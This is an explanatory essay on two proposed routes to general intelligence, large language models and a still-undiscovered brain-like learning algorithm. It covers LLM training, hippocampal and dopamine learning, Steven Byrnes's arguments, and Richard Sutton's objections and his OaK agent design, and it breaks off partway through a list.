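# Brain-like AGI and large language models as two paradigms for building artificial general intelligence

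## How a language model learns and how a brain learns

Brain-like AGI and large language models are two proposed routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of ability that people have. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network. Developers train it to predict text, then tune it to act as an assistant or agent. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Brain-like AGI, which does not exist yet, would learn by the same principles as the human brain. Some researchers expect improved LLMs to reach general intelligence. Others think it will require a learning algorithm that nobody has found yet, and many hold positions in between. Much of the disagreement stems from differences in how LLMs and brains learn.

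### Training a language model

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It does this through many layers of arithmetic, using adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, improves them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the quantity that training tries to make small, the loss:

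L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ]

Here θ stands for all the weights, xₜ for the token at position t, and E for the average over the training texts. For example, suppose a text reads "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.01, that position adds −ln 0.01, about 4.6, to the loss. A probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69, and a probability of 1 adds nothing.

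The training program then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. These slopes together make up the gradient, ∇L. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over and over with fresh text:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where η sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent (working versions add refinements to the step). Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the right answer at every position. That makes pretraining a form of imitation learning: the target is whatever the author wrote next. Grammar, facts and some arithmetic all help with prediction, so the weights come to hold them.

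DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, trained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them to process each token.

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, not to answer questions. Lambert shows what Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong pretrained model from Meta, produced after the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly named George W. Bush, then went on to mention Jeb Bush, John McCain, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Developers therefore train the model further. They usually begin with more imitation, using examples of instructions and good responses, and then turn to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns from rewards for its own actions.

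Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human judgements about which responses are better and train a second network, the reward model, to predict such judgements. Finally, they score the language model's new responses with the reward model and adjust its weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The method suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as tone or helpfulness.

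Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the predicted judgement with a check, such as whether a mathematics answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. If a model attempts a problem sixteen times and gets it right four times, the training algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in the four successful attempts and lowers it for the rest. If all sixteen attempts succeed or all fail, the weights get no useful signal, so many developers keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Tuning on example responses goes through the data once or twice, whereas RLVR can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. Lambert describes the effect as making behaviour that worked occasionally in the pretrained model work reliably. Much of what RLVR strengthens is the chain of thought, the text a model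 writes while working towards an answer.

DeepSeek used these stages in its own order. It trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, each first on example responses and then with RL. It then trained a single model to match the specialists' predictions on text that the single model had produced.

### Fixed weights and a temporary memory

After training, the weights normally stop changing. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the news site Transformer, gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that it did a good job, which has no effect on the weights. When a chatbot seems to remember a user from last month, the product has saved notes in a separate database and added them to the model's input. One reason to leave the weights alone is that users could train a live model into bad behaviour. Another is that new training tends to damage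 what the network learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A later section covers several methods for updating weights after release.

In use, a trained model can still take in new information through its context window, the stretch of text it can process at one time. The window holds the user's request, any documents or notes, and everything the model has written so far. The network computes temporary numbers (activations) for each token and keeps some of them to use when processing later tokens. This is enough for in-context learning, which means adapting to information in the current input while the weights stay fixed. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated this kind of learning in 2020. If the window contains twenty words of an invented language with their translations, the model can use those words in the next sentence, but it can't use them in a new session unless the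 list is supplied again.

Context windows have grown very large. DeepSeek's V4 models accept a million tokens, and storing the activations at that length takes a tenth or less of the memory the company's previous model needed. Even so, a full window holds about one 33-millionth of the text used to pretrain the larger model.

### Learning in a brain

Brains also learn by changing the strength of connections. Neurons signal to one another across junctions called synapses, and activity strengthens some synapses and weakens others. Synapse strengths resemble the weights in an artificial network. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) traces such networks to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated each neuron as a device that is either on or off and argued that a network of these devices could perform simple calculations. But a brain has no equivalent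 of a model's release date, because its synapses keep changing throughout life. A conversation in which someone recalls a friend's name also changes that person's synapses.

Learning new things quickly tends to overwrite old knowledge, while protecting that knowledge slows learning. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the brain handles this trade-off with two systems that learn at different speeds. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe, stores individual episodes quickly, sometimes after a single exposure. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, gradually learns what many episodes have in common, over days, months and years.

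The hippocampus and the cortex need different codes. Singh and Schapiro (2026), in *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, explain that only 1–2% of cells in the dentate gyrus, an early stage of the hippocampal circuit, fire at any moment. Two similar dinners therefore activate mostly different cells, and storing the second barely disturbs the memory of the first. But this code does not capture what the dinners share. In the cortex, similar experiences use overlapping sets of neurons, so what they share builds up in the connections. *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, a modelling study from 2023, gives the example of a neuron that helps to represent the word "bird" and receives strong input from neurons associated with wings and flight. Because many memories share those connections, a large, sudden change to store one would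 disturb the others. Learning slowly, with old and new material mixed, avoids this.

Slow learning needs repetition, and the brain seems to supply some of it internally. During rest and sleep, patterns of activity from waking experience reappear in sequence. Neuroscientists call this replay, and in a range of studies it has benefited later memory and behaviour. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro, 2026) cites experiments in which replay followed recent experience faithfully and others in which the order, the frequency of events or even the content differed.

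*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* examines human brain cells that respond to particular concepts. In the hippocampus, these cells fired more during ripples, both in slow-wave sleep and while people were awake. Ripples are brief bursts of fast electrical activity that accompany the storage of spatial memories in rodents. Cells that did not respond to concepts showed a similarly strong link to ripples, so the timing alone is weak evidence that a particular memory is being strengthened. The study also found that the reactivation reflected the contents of an episode but not the order of its events.

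The textbook account, in which the hippocampus records memories and the cortex later takes them over, is too simple. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation*, a review of the field, notes that memories change in form as the cortex absorbs them and that the hippocampus can stay involved. People also pick up regularities, such as which shape tends to follow which, within minutes, which is too fast for the cortex as the theory describes it. In two studies, patients with amnesia scored at or near chance on such tasks, which suggests that the hippocampus learns regularities too. Singh and Schapiro favour a model with a fast route inside the hippocampus for episodes and a somewhat slower one for regularities. Consistent with this model, a patient with damage specific to the dentate gyrus, which is on the episode route, could still learn regularities. The amnesia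 results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the patients were tested after the exposure and may have learned the patterns and then forgotten them.

### Dopamine and prediction error

Animals also learn what is worth pursuing. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, start the modern story with experiments on conditioning. Leon Kamin found that once a rat has fully learned that one cue predicts an outcome, a second cue presented alongside the first teaches it nothing new. The outcome holds no surprise, so there is nothing to learn from. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto built this idea into an algorithm, temporal-difference (TD) learning. At each moment the learner is in some state s, and it keeps an estimate V(s) of the reward still to come. When it moves to the next state s′ and receives reward r, it computes an error:

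δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The learner then shifts V(s) by a fraction of δ.

Suppose a monkey sees a light, waits a moment, and gets juice, which counts as a reward of 1. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and each update moves the value estimate V halfway to its target. All estimates start at zero.

- **First trial.** Between the light and the pause nothing happens: δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. Then the juice arrives and δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so V(pause) rises to 0.5.
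- **Second trial.** Now the step from light to pause has an error of its own: δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and V(light) rises to 0.225. The juice is less of a surprise, with δ = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
- **After many trials.** V(pause) settles at 1 and V(light) at 0.9. The juice now produces δ = 1 − 1 = 0. The light comes at unpredictable times, from a state with value 0, so its appearance produces δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81. If the juice fails to come, δ = 0 − 1 = −1.

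So the error moves from the reward back to the earliest reliable sign of it, even though the learner only compares neighbouring moments. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in macaques behave much like this. Between 55% and 80% of the recorded neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or at a cue that predicted one, did not respond to a fully expected reward, and fell below their normal rate when an expected reward did not arrive. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* describes how dopamine activity dips when a late reward was due and jumps when it comes.

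In a later experiment, stimulating dopamine neurons with light made rats learn about a cue that Kamin's effect would otherwise have blocked. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) tested the subtraction directly in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*. They stimulated a group of mouse neurons whose activity behaves like V, using seven different patterns of light pulses, and recorded the dopamine response. It rose when stimulation began, dropped when stimulation ended, and stayed slightly below baseline while stimulation held steady, as the formula predicts for γ below 1. They estimated γ at 0.53 per second, so a reward two seconds away counts for 0.28 of its full value. This estimate is far from settled, since one earlier study of mice arrived at 0.56 and another at about 0.9.

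The TD theory does not fit some other findings. Many dopamine neurons do not carry the signal it describes, and dopamine also plays a part in learning that involves no reward. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the theory substantially or to abandon it. One possible successor extends the idea of prediction error to errors about what will happen next, whether or not it is valuable.

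RL on language models is related to this process, but the algorithm that DeepSeek used for its specialists compares the reward for one whole response with the rewards for other responses to the same request, instead of keeping a running estimate V.

### The two processes side by side

| | Large language model | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | Mostly text by people, then examples, feedback and scored attempts | The person's own senses and actions, including what others say and write |
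| When the weights change | During training; normally fixed in use | Throughout life |
| Amount of data | 33 trillion tokens for DeepSeek's larger V4 model | One person's experience, with far fewer words |
| Source of goals | Patterns in human text, then rewards that developers choose | Innate drives and rewards, which learning extends to new things |
| Power use | Hundreds of watts or more per chip, with thousands of chips in a large training run | About 20 watts |

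The power row is the most striking but probably the least important for this debate. A machine that needed a thousand times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts, which would cost $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### What "brain-like" means

The term brain-like AGI comes up most often in the work of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. His series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* concerns a possible AGI algorithm that uses "similar principles of learning and cognition as the human brain", whether programmers copy those principles from neuroscience or discover them independently. Byrnes describes the brain as combining large-scale learning algorithms, in the cortex among other places, with specific reflexes that evolution built into the hypothalamus and brainstem (the next section gives his argument that much of the cortex runs a single algorithm). He considers the most telling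 mark of a brain-like system to be a kind of RL in which the system learns a model of the world, learns to estimate how good a situation is, and chooses its thoughts and actions accordingly.

Brain-like AGI differs from three things that sound similar. Whole brain emulation would scan one particular brain and simulate it in detail, so the result would begin with that person's memories and character. A brain-like AGI would begin knowing very little and have to learn. It also need not have human motives, since its programmers would write its innate rewards. Neuromorphic chips are hardware with circuits modelled on neurons and synapses. They could run many sorts of algorithm, and a brain-like AGI might well run on ordinary chips. Artificial neural networks, a family that goes back to McCulloch and Pitts and includes every LLM, are only loosely inspired by neurons and do not necessarily learn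 as a brain does.

### Two definitions of AGI

People in this debate often mean different things by "AGI", which accounts for some of their disagreement. Byrnes means a system that can devise and carry out large projects by itself, using language, science and technology as adults and human societies do. His example is the moon landing. Humans evolved no special capacity for space travel, but they invented the science, machines and organisation they needed. Such a system may fail at a problem on the first try, but it can then build a tool for it or find a way to avoid it.

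The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of benchmarks that François Chollet began in 2019. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation's *ARC-AGI Series* rejects the popular definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work. It argues that developers with unlimited training data can make a system skilled at almost any task, and that this skill shows little about how well the system would cope with something new. The foundation's latest benchmark tests how efficiently a player learns, using small turn-based games that come without instructions or a stated goal. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time, and reasoning between moves doesn't count against it.

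Suppose a system has practised on ten million programming tasks and can build and maintain a large piece of software for a year without help. Byrnes would consider this substantial evidence of AGI, though he would want to see the same ability in unfamiliar fields. Under the ARC definition, the software counts for little until somebody knows how much practice a person would have needed. A system that mastered every new game as fast as a human but lost track of month-long projects would beat the ARC benchmark but fall short of Byrnes's definition. Strictly, it would also fall short of the foundation's own definition, because managing a long project is a skill that humans acquire.

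*Definitional alignment before capability alignment (2026)*, a comparison of AGI definitions, finds that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while those based on efficiency can be so narrow that the benchmark measures skill at one class of puzzle. Byrnes's definition avoids the first problem by requiring whole projects in any field, but that makes it difficult to test. A project on the scale of the moon landing takes years, and much of its success depends on people and institutions outside the system's control.

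## The case for an undiscovered brain-like algorithm

Steven Byrnes thinks that LLMs are the wrong class of algorithm for AGI and that the human brain already runs the right one. In *Foom & Doom 1*, a June 2025 essay that he has since added to, he argues that human intelligence comes mostly from the cortex, which is one learning algorithm repeated many times over and starts out nearly blank. The genome that builds the cortex is small, yet the cortex enabled humans to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which has much to do with surviving on the African savannah. He concludes that there must be a fairly compact method for figuring things out, which he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He believes that LLMs lack this core and that researchers compensate with enormous amounts of computing and engineering.

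### What Byrnes expects LLMs never to do

Byrnes's usual example is building a company. An AI would have to write a business plan, found the firm and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human intervention. Groups of people do this without outside help. If people were like current AI systems, Byrnes writes, they could do parts of the work, but angels would have to keep turning up to assign tasks and keep the project on course. He expects that no LLM will ever build such a company on its own, even if developers add images, RLVR or supporting software.

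The task is hard because nobody can list its parts beforehand. When Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, no one could have trained him to run a modern cloud computing business, because none existed. He and his employees came up with it years later.

The discussion under *Foom & Doom 1* uses a more ordinary example, running a restaurant. Byrnes thinks people who expect LLMs to reach AGI usually picture a research project in which somebody collects emails and files from successful restaurateurs, fine-tunes a model on them, and perhaps builds a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. Human owners don't prepare that way. One commenter doubted that the difference matters much, because people go to school, and AI systems would end up in the same place if they could make their own training material quickly and cheaply. Byrnes agrees that they would if they could do this, but he worries that such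 material is often slow or expensive to gather and that sometimes it doesn't exist.

He still held this view in July 2026. In the comments on his post *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, he wrote that humans can do a kind of "figuring things out", especially over long stretches of time, that LLMs can't do, "not now and not ever". He admitted he finds it tricky to turn this into concrete predictions. He is confident that LLMs will not wipe out humanity and go on to invent technology centuries beyond ours and colonise the galaxy. With less confidence, he leans towards thinking that they couldn't wipe out humanity even if they perished afterwards.

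That means LLMs could improve a lot without doing anything he firmly rules out. The clearest test is building a billion-dollar company. An LLM that did this would refute him, but failure would be little evidence for some years, since very few people succeed at this either.

### One algorithm across the cortex

Byrnes counts about 100 million repeating units in the human cortex, each with six or so layers that have their own types of neuron and patterns of connection. *Why 16 billion cortical neurons are not enough*, a neuroscientist's essay in Engelsberg Ideas, gives 16 billion as the average number of neurons, which works out at about 160 per unit. Byrnes takes the repetition as a sign that the units all run more or less the same learning algorithm on different inputs. A patch becomes visual cortex if its signals come from the eyes, or auditory cortex if they come from the ears.

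"Blank" refers to the connection strengths, which in his view start out random, like an LLM's weights before pretraining. The layers, the cell types and the main long-distance routes come from the genome.

In the best-known test of this idea, from around 2000, the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets so that visual signals reached the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. Neurons there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in visual cortex do, and the animals reacted to lights on this pathway as things they saw. But the map of angles was less orderly than in normal visual cortex, and vision through the rerouted pathway was less sharp.

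The anatomical evidence is similarly mixed. Regions of the cortex differ in thickness and cell density. The fourth layer, where many sensory signals arrive, is thick in visual cortex and hard to make out in motor cortex. These differences could reflect different settings of one algorithm, which Byrnes's qualifier "more-or-less" allows. His reading of the evidence is reasonable, and his argument doesn't need a stricter one.

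But LLMs are uniform too. Almost all of them use the transformer, a network design made of one block of arithmetic stacked dozens of times. A uniform cortex is good evidence that the brain has a general learning method, but it gives no reason to think that this method is better than a transformer's, or even very different.

### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so holds two bits:

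3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 775 megabytes

At one byte per weight, DeepSeek's larger V4 model takes up 1,600 gigabytes, about 2,000 times the size of the genome.

The genome is too small to hold a wiring diagram of the brain, let alone the contents of an education. Suppose each of the 16 billion cortical neurons had only 1,000 connections, which is a low figure. Identifying the neuron at the other end of a connection takes 34 bits, because 2³⁴ is about 17 billion. The full list would take up about 68 terabytes, nearly 90,000 times what the genome can hold. So the genome has to contain rules for growing a network and for changing it with experience.

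Those rules may not be simple. Common estimates are that natural selection preserves around 8 to 10% of the genome, meaning that creatures with different letters in those places tended to leave fewer descendants. That share is 250 to 310 million letters, or roughly 60 to 80 megabytes. At 40 bytes a line, 60 megabytes would make a program of one and a half million lines.

Most of them have nothing to do with learning, of course, since the same genome must build a liver and an immune system. One participant in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* put the part that codes for the brain at about a megabyte, but gave no derivation. A megabyte of densely interlocking rules could still be very hard to work out. (A later section considers whether evolution's long search counts as a kind of pretraining.)

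Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who wrote a detailed reply to Byrnes, pointed out that simple things can take a long time to find. He thinks the core of a modern LLM would fit in a 30-page guide, yet developing it took many years of research. He also expects the brain's algorithm to be far more complex than an LLM's, even counting only the parts that learn from scratch.

Another commenter argued that evolution makes small changes and keeps those that help, so the brain's algorithm was probably assembled from many separately useful innovations. There might be twenty, each hard to discover, and the genome has ample room for that many. If so, researchers would find them one at a time, and partial versions of the algorithm would already be useful.

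Byrnes replied that a half-finished version might be useful to an animal but worse than an LLM at everything it can do, so hardly anyone would notice it. A third participant added that people who copy a finished machine don't have to retrace its history. Engineers developed the steam engine from cruder engines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. That is a fair point about the order in which the pieces are built, but it doesn't reduce the number of pieces. Calling the algorithm "simple(ish)" is a guess that this number is small, and the size of the genome is compatible with a small number or a fairly large one.

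### One design, many inventions

Byrnes's second reason to expect a simple algorithm is that not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. The two genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, and roughly half of those changes happened on the human side. A list of those human changes would fit in a few tens of megabytes, and most of them probably have no effect. The remainder can't have produced separate faculties for chemistry, contract law and orbital mechanics. Eight billion people share more or less one brain design, and those who want to learn industrial design can do so.

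According to Engelsberg Ideas, the human brain is built like any other primate's. Primates pack far more neurons into a given volume than most other mammals do. Humans have the largest primate brain, so they have three times as many cortical neurons as an African elephant, although the elephant's cortex is twice as big. If the step from ape to human came mostly from enlarging the same kind of brain, a general learning method seems a better explanation than a collection of special tricks.

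But anyone who expects LLMs to reach AGI can use the same fact. An existing design gained dramatic new abilities when it got bigger, and LLM developers have been betting that theirs will too.

The brain's design alone does not explain human technology. *Homo sapiens* is around 300,000 years old and farming around 12,000, so humans had this design for some 96% of their history without farming. Rockets required large populations, writing, and ideas that people had accumulated over a long time. Byrnes allows for this by comparing groups of humans with groups of AI systems. That is the right comparison, but it weakens the inference from rockets to a simple core, since some of what made rockets possible was never in any single brain.

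### Learning and steering

A cortex that starts out blank also needs something to make it learn useful things. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes calls the cortex and the other parts of the brain that learn from scratch the "learning subsystem", and the hypothalamus and brainstem the "steering subsystem". The steering subsystem has evolved reflexes and also supplies the rewards that the learning subsystem learns from.

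When a child eats a bitter berry, circuits in the brainstem produce a grimace and an unpleasant signal without any learning. These circuits can't recognise a berry, but the cortex can once the child has seen a few. The learning subsystem comes to predict the unpleasant signal from the sight of the fruit, through something like the prediction errors that dopamine neurons carry. After that, seeing the berry is enough to put the child off, and eventually so is a parent's warning.

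The arrangement works around a limit on genes, which cannot refer directly to the concept "berry" or "friend" because the cortex forms those concepts later, in neurons that differ from one person to the next. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes's January 2026 update, nevertheless traces all human motives, including concern for other people, to the steering subsystem.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls this division a remarkable synthesis. Its author proposed a related idea in 2016, that evolution gave the brain many highly specific cost functions, which are measures of error that learning reduces. Different cost functions might train different parts of the cortex, so that each animal learns what its way of life requires.

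The division is convenient for Byrnes's thesis because it lets him assign much of the brain's untidy, species-specific detail to the steering subsystem, which the builders of an AGI could replace with their own rewards. But some of that detail may do more than set goals. Babies attend to faces and voices from birth, and this could be a large part of why they learn language so fast. If a learner needs many such innate tendencies to become intelligent at all, then the part worth copying is larger and more complicated than the cortex.

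In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, a commenter who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions, raised a related objection. The commenter suggested that the cortex might do roughly what a transformer does, building a large predictive model of the world. In that case, LLMs would be missing the subcortical parts, and AGI would be an LLM with some extra pieces attached.

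Byrnes considers the cortex the "secret sauce". He told another commenter that the brain's other components are either irrelevant to LLMs or already familiar to LLM developers, who know about feedback loops and temporal-difference learning and use them wherever they help.

Experiments on simple learning show how hard it is to assign an ability to one brain structure. An animal that hears a tone just before a puff of air to the eye soon learns to blink at the tone, and damage to the cerebellum prevents this. If there is a silent gap between the tone and the puff, the animal also needs the hippocampus and part of the prefrontal cortex. Learned fear depends on the amygdala. Byrnes acknowledges that the cortex works together with the thalamus, basal ganglia and other regions. His claim is therefore about where the *unknown* ingredient lies, and no experiment has tested that directly.

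His main evidence is that nobody can explain what the cortical layers do. The dozens of existing theories contradict each other, and the simulations based on them are toy models. He argues that a complete and correct theory would let somebody write a program that sees, talks, reasons and founds companies.

Researchers may already have found much of the algorithm without recognising it. A critic in the same discussion quoted Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, as saying that machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The critic added that several designs quite unlike the transformer, such as Mamba and RWKV, perform about as well as it does. Their similar performance might mean that there is no much better algorithm to find or, as another participant replied, that they all share the limits of the same general approach.

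### Learning that is not imitation

Byrnes's positive case for a different kind of learning relies on two examples, one of which is a sign language created by deaf children in Nicaragua. Until the late 1970s, these children had no shared sign language. New schools then brought many of them together. The children arrived with gestures they had made up at home, and the teachers concentrated on spoken Spanish. Over the following years the pupils, especially the younger ones, developed a sign language with a grammar that no adult had taught them. Byrnes remarks that an LLM trained from random weights on data with no grammatical language in it would never start producing any.

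Byrnes is surely right about LLMs, because pretraining only rewards a network for matching its data. But other neural networks can do a little of what the Nicaraguan children did. In 2017 Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel put simple simulated agents in a shared environment and trained them on tasks that required cooperation. The agents began to exchange symbols with consistent meanings and some structure. When a reader raised this, Byrnes answered that those agents were not LLMs and did no imitation learning. That's true, but it means the Nicaraguan example shows a difference between imitation and other kinds of learning, rather than between brains and artificial networks.

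Many linguists regard Nicaraguan Sign Language as some of the best evidence that children are born with machinery specifically for grammar. If they are right, part of the grammar came from the genome, which is hard to reconcile with a blank cortex. A general learner with a strong urge to communicate might produce the same result, but someone would have to show that.

The other example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program introduced in 2017 that mastered chess, shogi and Go without studying human games. Its network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. A search procedure uses those estimates to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. The program plays against itself, and training adjusts the network to match the moves that the search rated highest and the results of the games. As the network improves,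 so does the search, which then produces better targets for training the network.

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to start out knowing nothing and work its way up to human understanding without text to copy from. He sees no particular reason for its understanding to stop at that level.

By Greenblatt's reading of the figures, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, rose from about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to somewhat above the best between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run. He also noted that Go and chess programs as a whole took many years to cross the human range, and that imitating human players got some of them quite close to the top.

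The larger difficulty is that Go has exact rules, a perfect simulator and an unambiguous result, and losing a game does no harm. Someone running a company has none of these advantages. People manage without them, as Byrnes would point out, but AlphaZero's success doesn't explain how.

In his July 2026 post, Byrnes used AlphaZero to say what he thinks RL does *not* do for LLMs. AlphaZero built up its own body of chess and Go knowledge and went past what people had accumulated over centuries. LLMs absorb the human body of knowledge through imitation, and RLVR then adjusts it a little. He offered a made-up calculation. Suppose a random network has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of completing some task, pretraining raises this to 0.1%, and RLVR raises it to 90%. One can count the doublings at each stage:

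- **Pretraining:** log₂(10⁻³ ÷ 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322
- **RLVR:** log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.001) ≈ 10

So imitation accounts for nearly all of the distance, even though the last ten doublings turn a useless system into a useful one. Byrnes compares imitation's contribution to Mount Everest and that of the last ten doublings to an elephant.

The calculation itself is sound, but a commenter objected that it treats the quantity of information as a measure of its importance. A better way of reasoning might take up very little information and matter a great deal, while the name of a bakery's best-known pastry also takes up information and hardly matters. The objection seems right, and it also applies to the original thesis, since a *simple* core of intelligence would by definition be a small amount of information. Byrnes therefore can't infer from the small size of RLVR's contribution that it lacks such a core. He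 needs the separate argument, discussed in later sections, that imitation with fixed weights can't produce deep new understanding.

### Why has nobody found it?

One objection is that if a far more powerful algorithm existed, someone should have discovered it by now, because it would make its owner a fortune. Byrnes concedes that potentially very profitable technologies rarely arrive as sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he lists a few exceptions: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the bowling-pin-shaped "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also mentions causal inference, the study of how to tell cause from correlation, which confused people for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it a clear framework.

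Nuclear physics is a closer analogy to AGI than the suitcase or the bat. Physicists had to understand the nucleus before they could produce a chain reaction, and AGI may likewise require some understanding that researchers still lack. The suitcase and the bat are weaker analogies because nobody was spending billions on either.

Byrnes's other example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 that carried a million-dollar prize and was still unsolved when he wrote. He argued that people can fail to solve a problem for a very long time even though it has an elegant solution. That is possible, but the example can't show that general intelligence has such a solution.

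LLMs may also help people find the algorithm. Byrnes predicted that they would assist in the search for a new paradigm much as search engines and programming libraries do, but would not discover it themselves. LLMs have since produced new results in mathematics, which makes that comparison look too modest. In the comments on his July 2026 post, Byrnes played down one of these results, on the unit distance conjecture in geometry, writing that mathematicians who know the background can quickly understand the solution with the concepts they already have.

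Some people think nobody has found such an algorithm because researchers lacked the hardware. Greenblatt observed in 2025 that a training run using roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime had only recently fallen to about $200,000, so few people had been able to experiment at that scale. Byrnes can use this explanation only partly, because he thinks a brain-like AGI could learn from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics card, which many researchers have owned for years. The less computation the algorithm needs, the more surprising it is that nobody has found it, and the more he has to assume that the missing idea is hard to think of.

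He considers the brain itself his strongest reply. Human brains learn to do things that no AI does yet, so there is something left to discover about learning. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that AGI is impossible, but a weaker one to someone who expects LLMs to reach it, because showing that one route works doesn't rule out another.

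## Other research programmes that aim to replace language models

Several researchers also expect something other than LLMs to reach general intelligence, but they disagree with Byrnes and with one another about what it will be. Richard Sutton, who helped invent temporal-difference learning, wants agents that learn from the consequences of their own actions. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants systems that predict the world in an abstract representation and use those predictions to plan. The Thousand Brains Project builds software based on a theory of how the cortex works. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks current models generalise badly but has not disclosed his remedy.

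### Sutton's objection to language models

In *Richard Sutton*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argues that LLMs learn what a person would say in a situation, not what would happen. An agent that learns from experience predicts the result of an action, acts, and finds out whether it was right, but an LLM with fixed weights gets no such correction. Sutton also argues that predicting the next token isn't a goal, because the prediction doesn't change anything in the world. He says that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so the model can't have prior knowledge of what is right to say.

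Patel pointed out that an LLM will predict a user's reply if someone asks it to. Sutton answered that the model still wouldn't adjust when the prediction failed. He is right about a model whose weights are fixed, but his broader claim goes too far. Pretraining text includes both sides of conversations, the results of experiments and the error messages that followed bad code. To predict this text, a model has to predict what happened, though only as the text records it. But during pretraining it can't choose an action to answer a question that the text leaves open.

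RLVR lets a model act and see the result, and it supplies a goal. Sutton accepts that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he regards mathematics as a special case because a machine can compute the consequences of a mathematical step, whereas it has to learn how the physical world behaves. Coding agents fall between the two, because they run programs and observe what happens in an environment that is real but unusually orderly.

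Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that methods that scale with computing power eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. LLM developers often cite it to support their approach. Sutton thinks LLMs are an example of both kinds of method, since they use enormous amounts of computing power but depend on what people have written. He expects systems that gather their own data to overtake them. When Patel asked why an LLM couldn't be the starting point for such a system, Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice, and speculated that this may be because researchers become attached to it.

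His business partner Khurram Javed holds a milder view. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed says that developers can do as much pretraining as they like and that the big disagreement is over whether learning should stop afterwards. Many LLM developers would agree with him.

Both men argue that lifelong learning is necessary because of what they call the big world hypothesis. The world contains many other agents, each about as complicated as the learner, so no learner can model all of it. The learner has to use approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. A new employee, for instance, has to learn what their particular clients like, which no training set could have covered.

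### How OaK would work

Sutton's proposed agent has four parts. A policy chooses actions, a value function estimates how well things are going, a perception component works out the current situation, and a transition model predicts what each action would lead to. The agent learns the transition model from everything it senses, not only from reward.

OaK, short for "options and knowledge", adds a way for the agent to invent its own abstractions. An option is a way of behaving plus a condition for stopping, such as walking until one reaches the kitchen. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of a talk by Sutton, lists five steps. Sutton likes to illustrate the idea with a video of a baby playing, and a rattle will do here:

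1. The agent constructs a feature from signals it already has, such as "the rattle is sounding".
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature occur.
3. It learns an option that achieves this, by trial and error.
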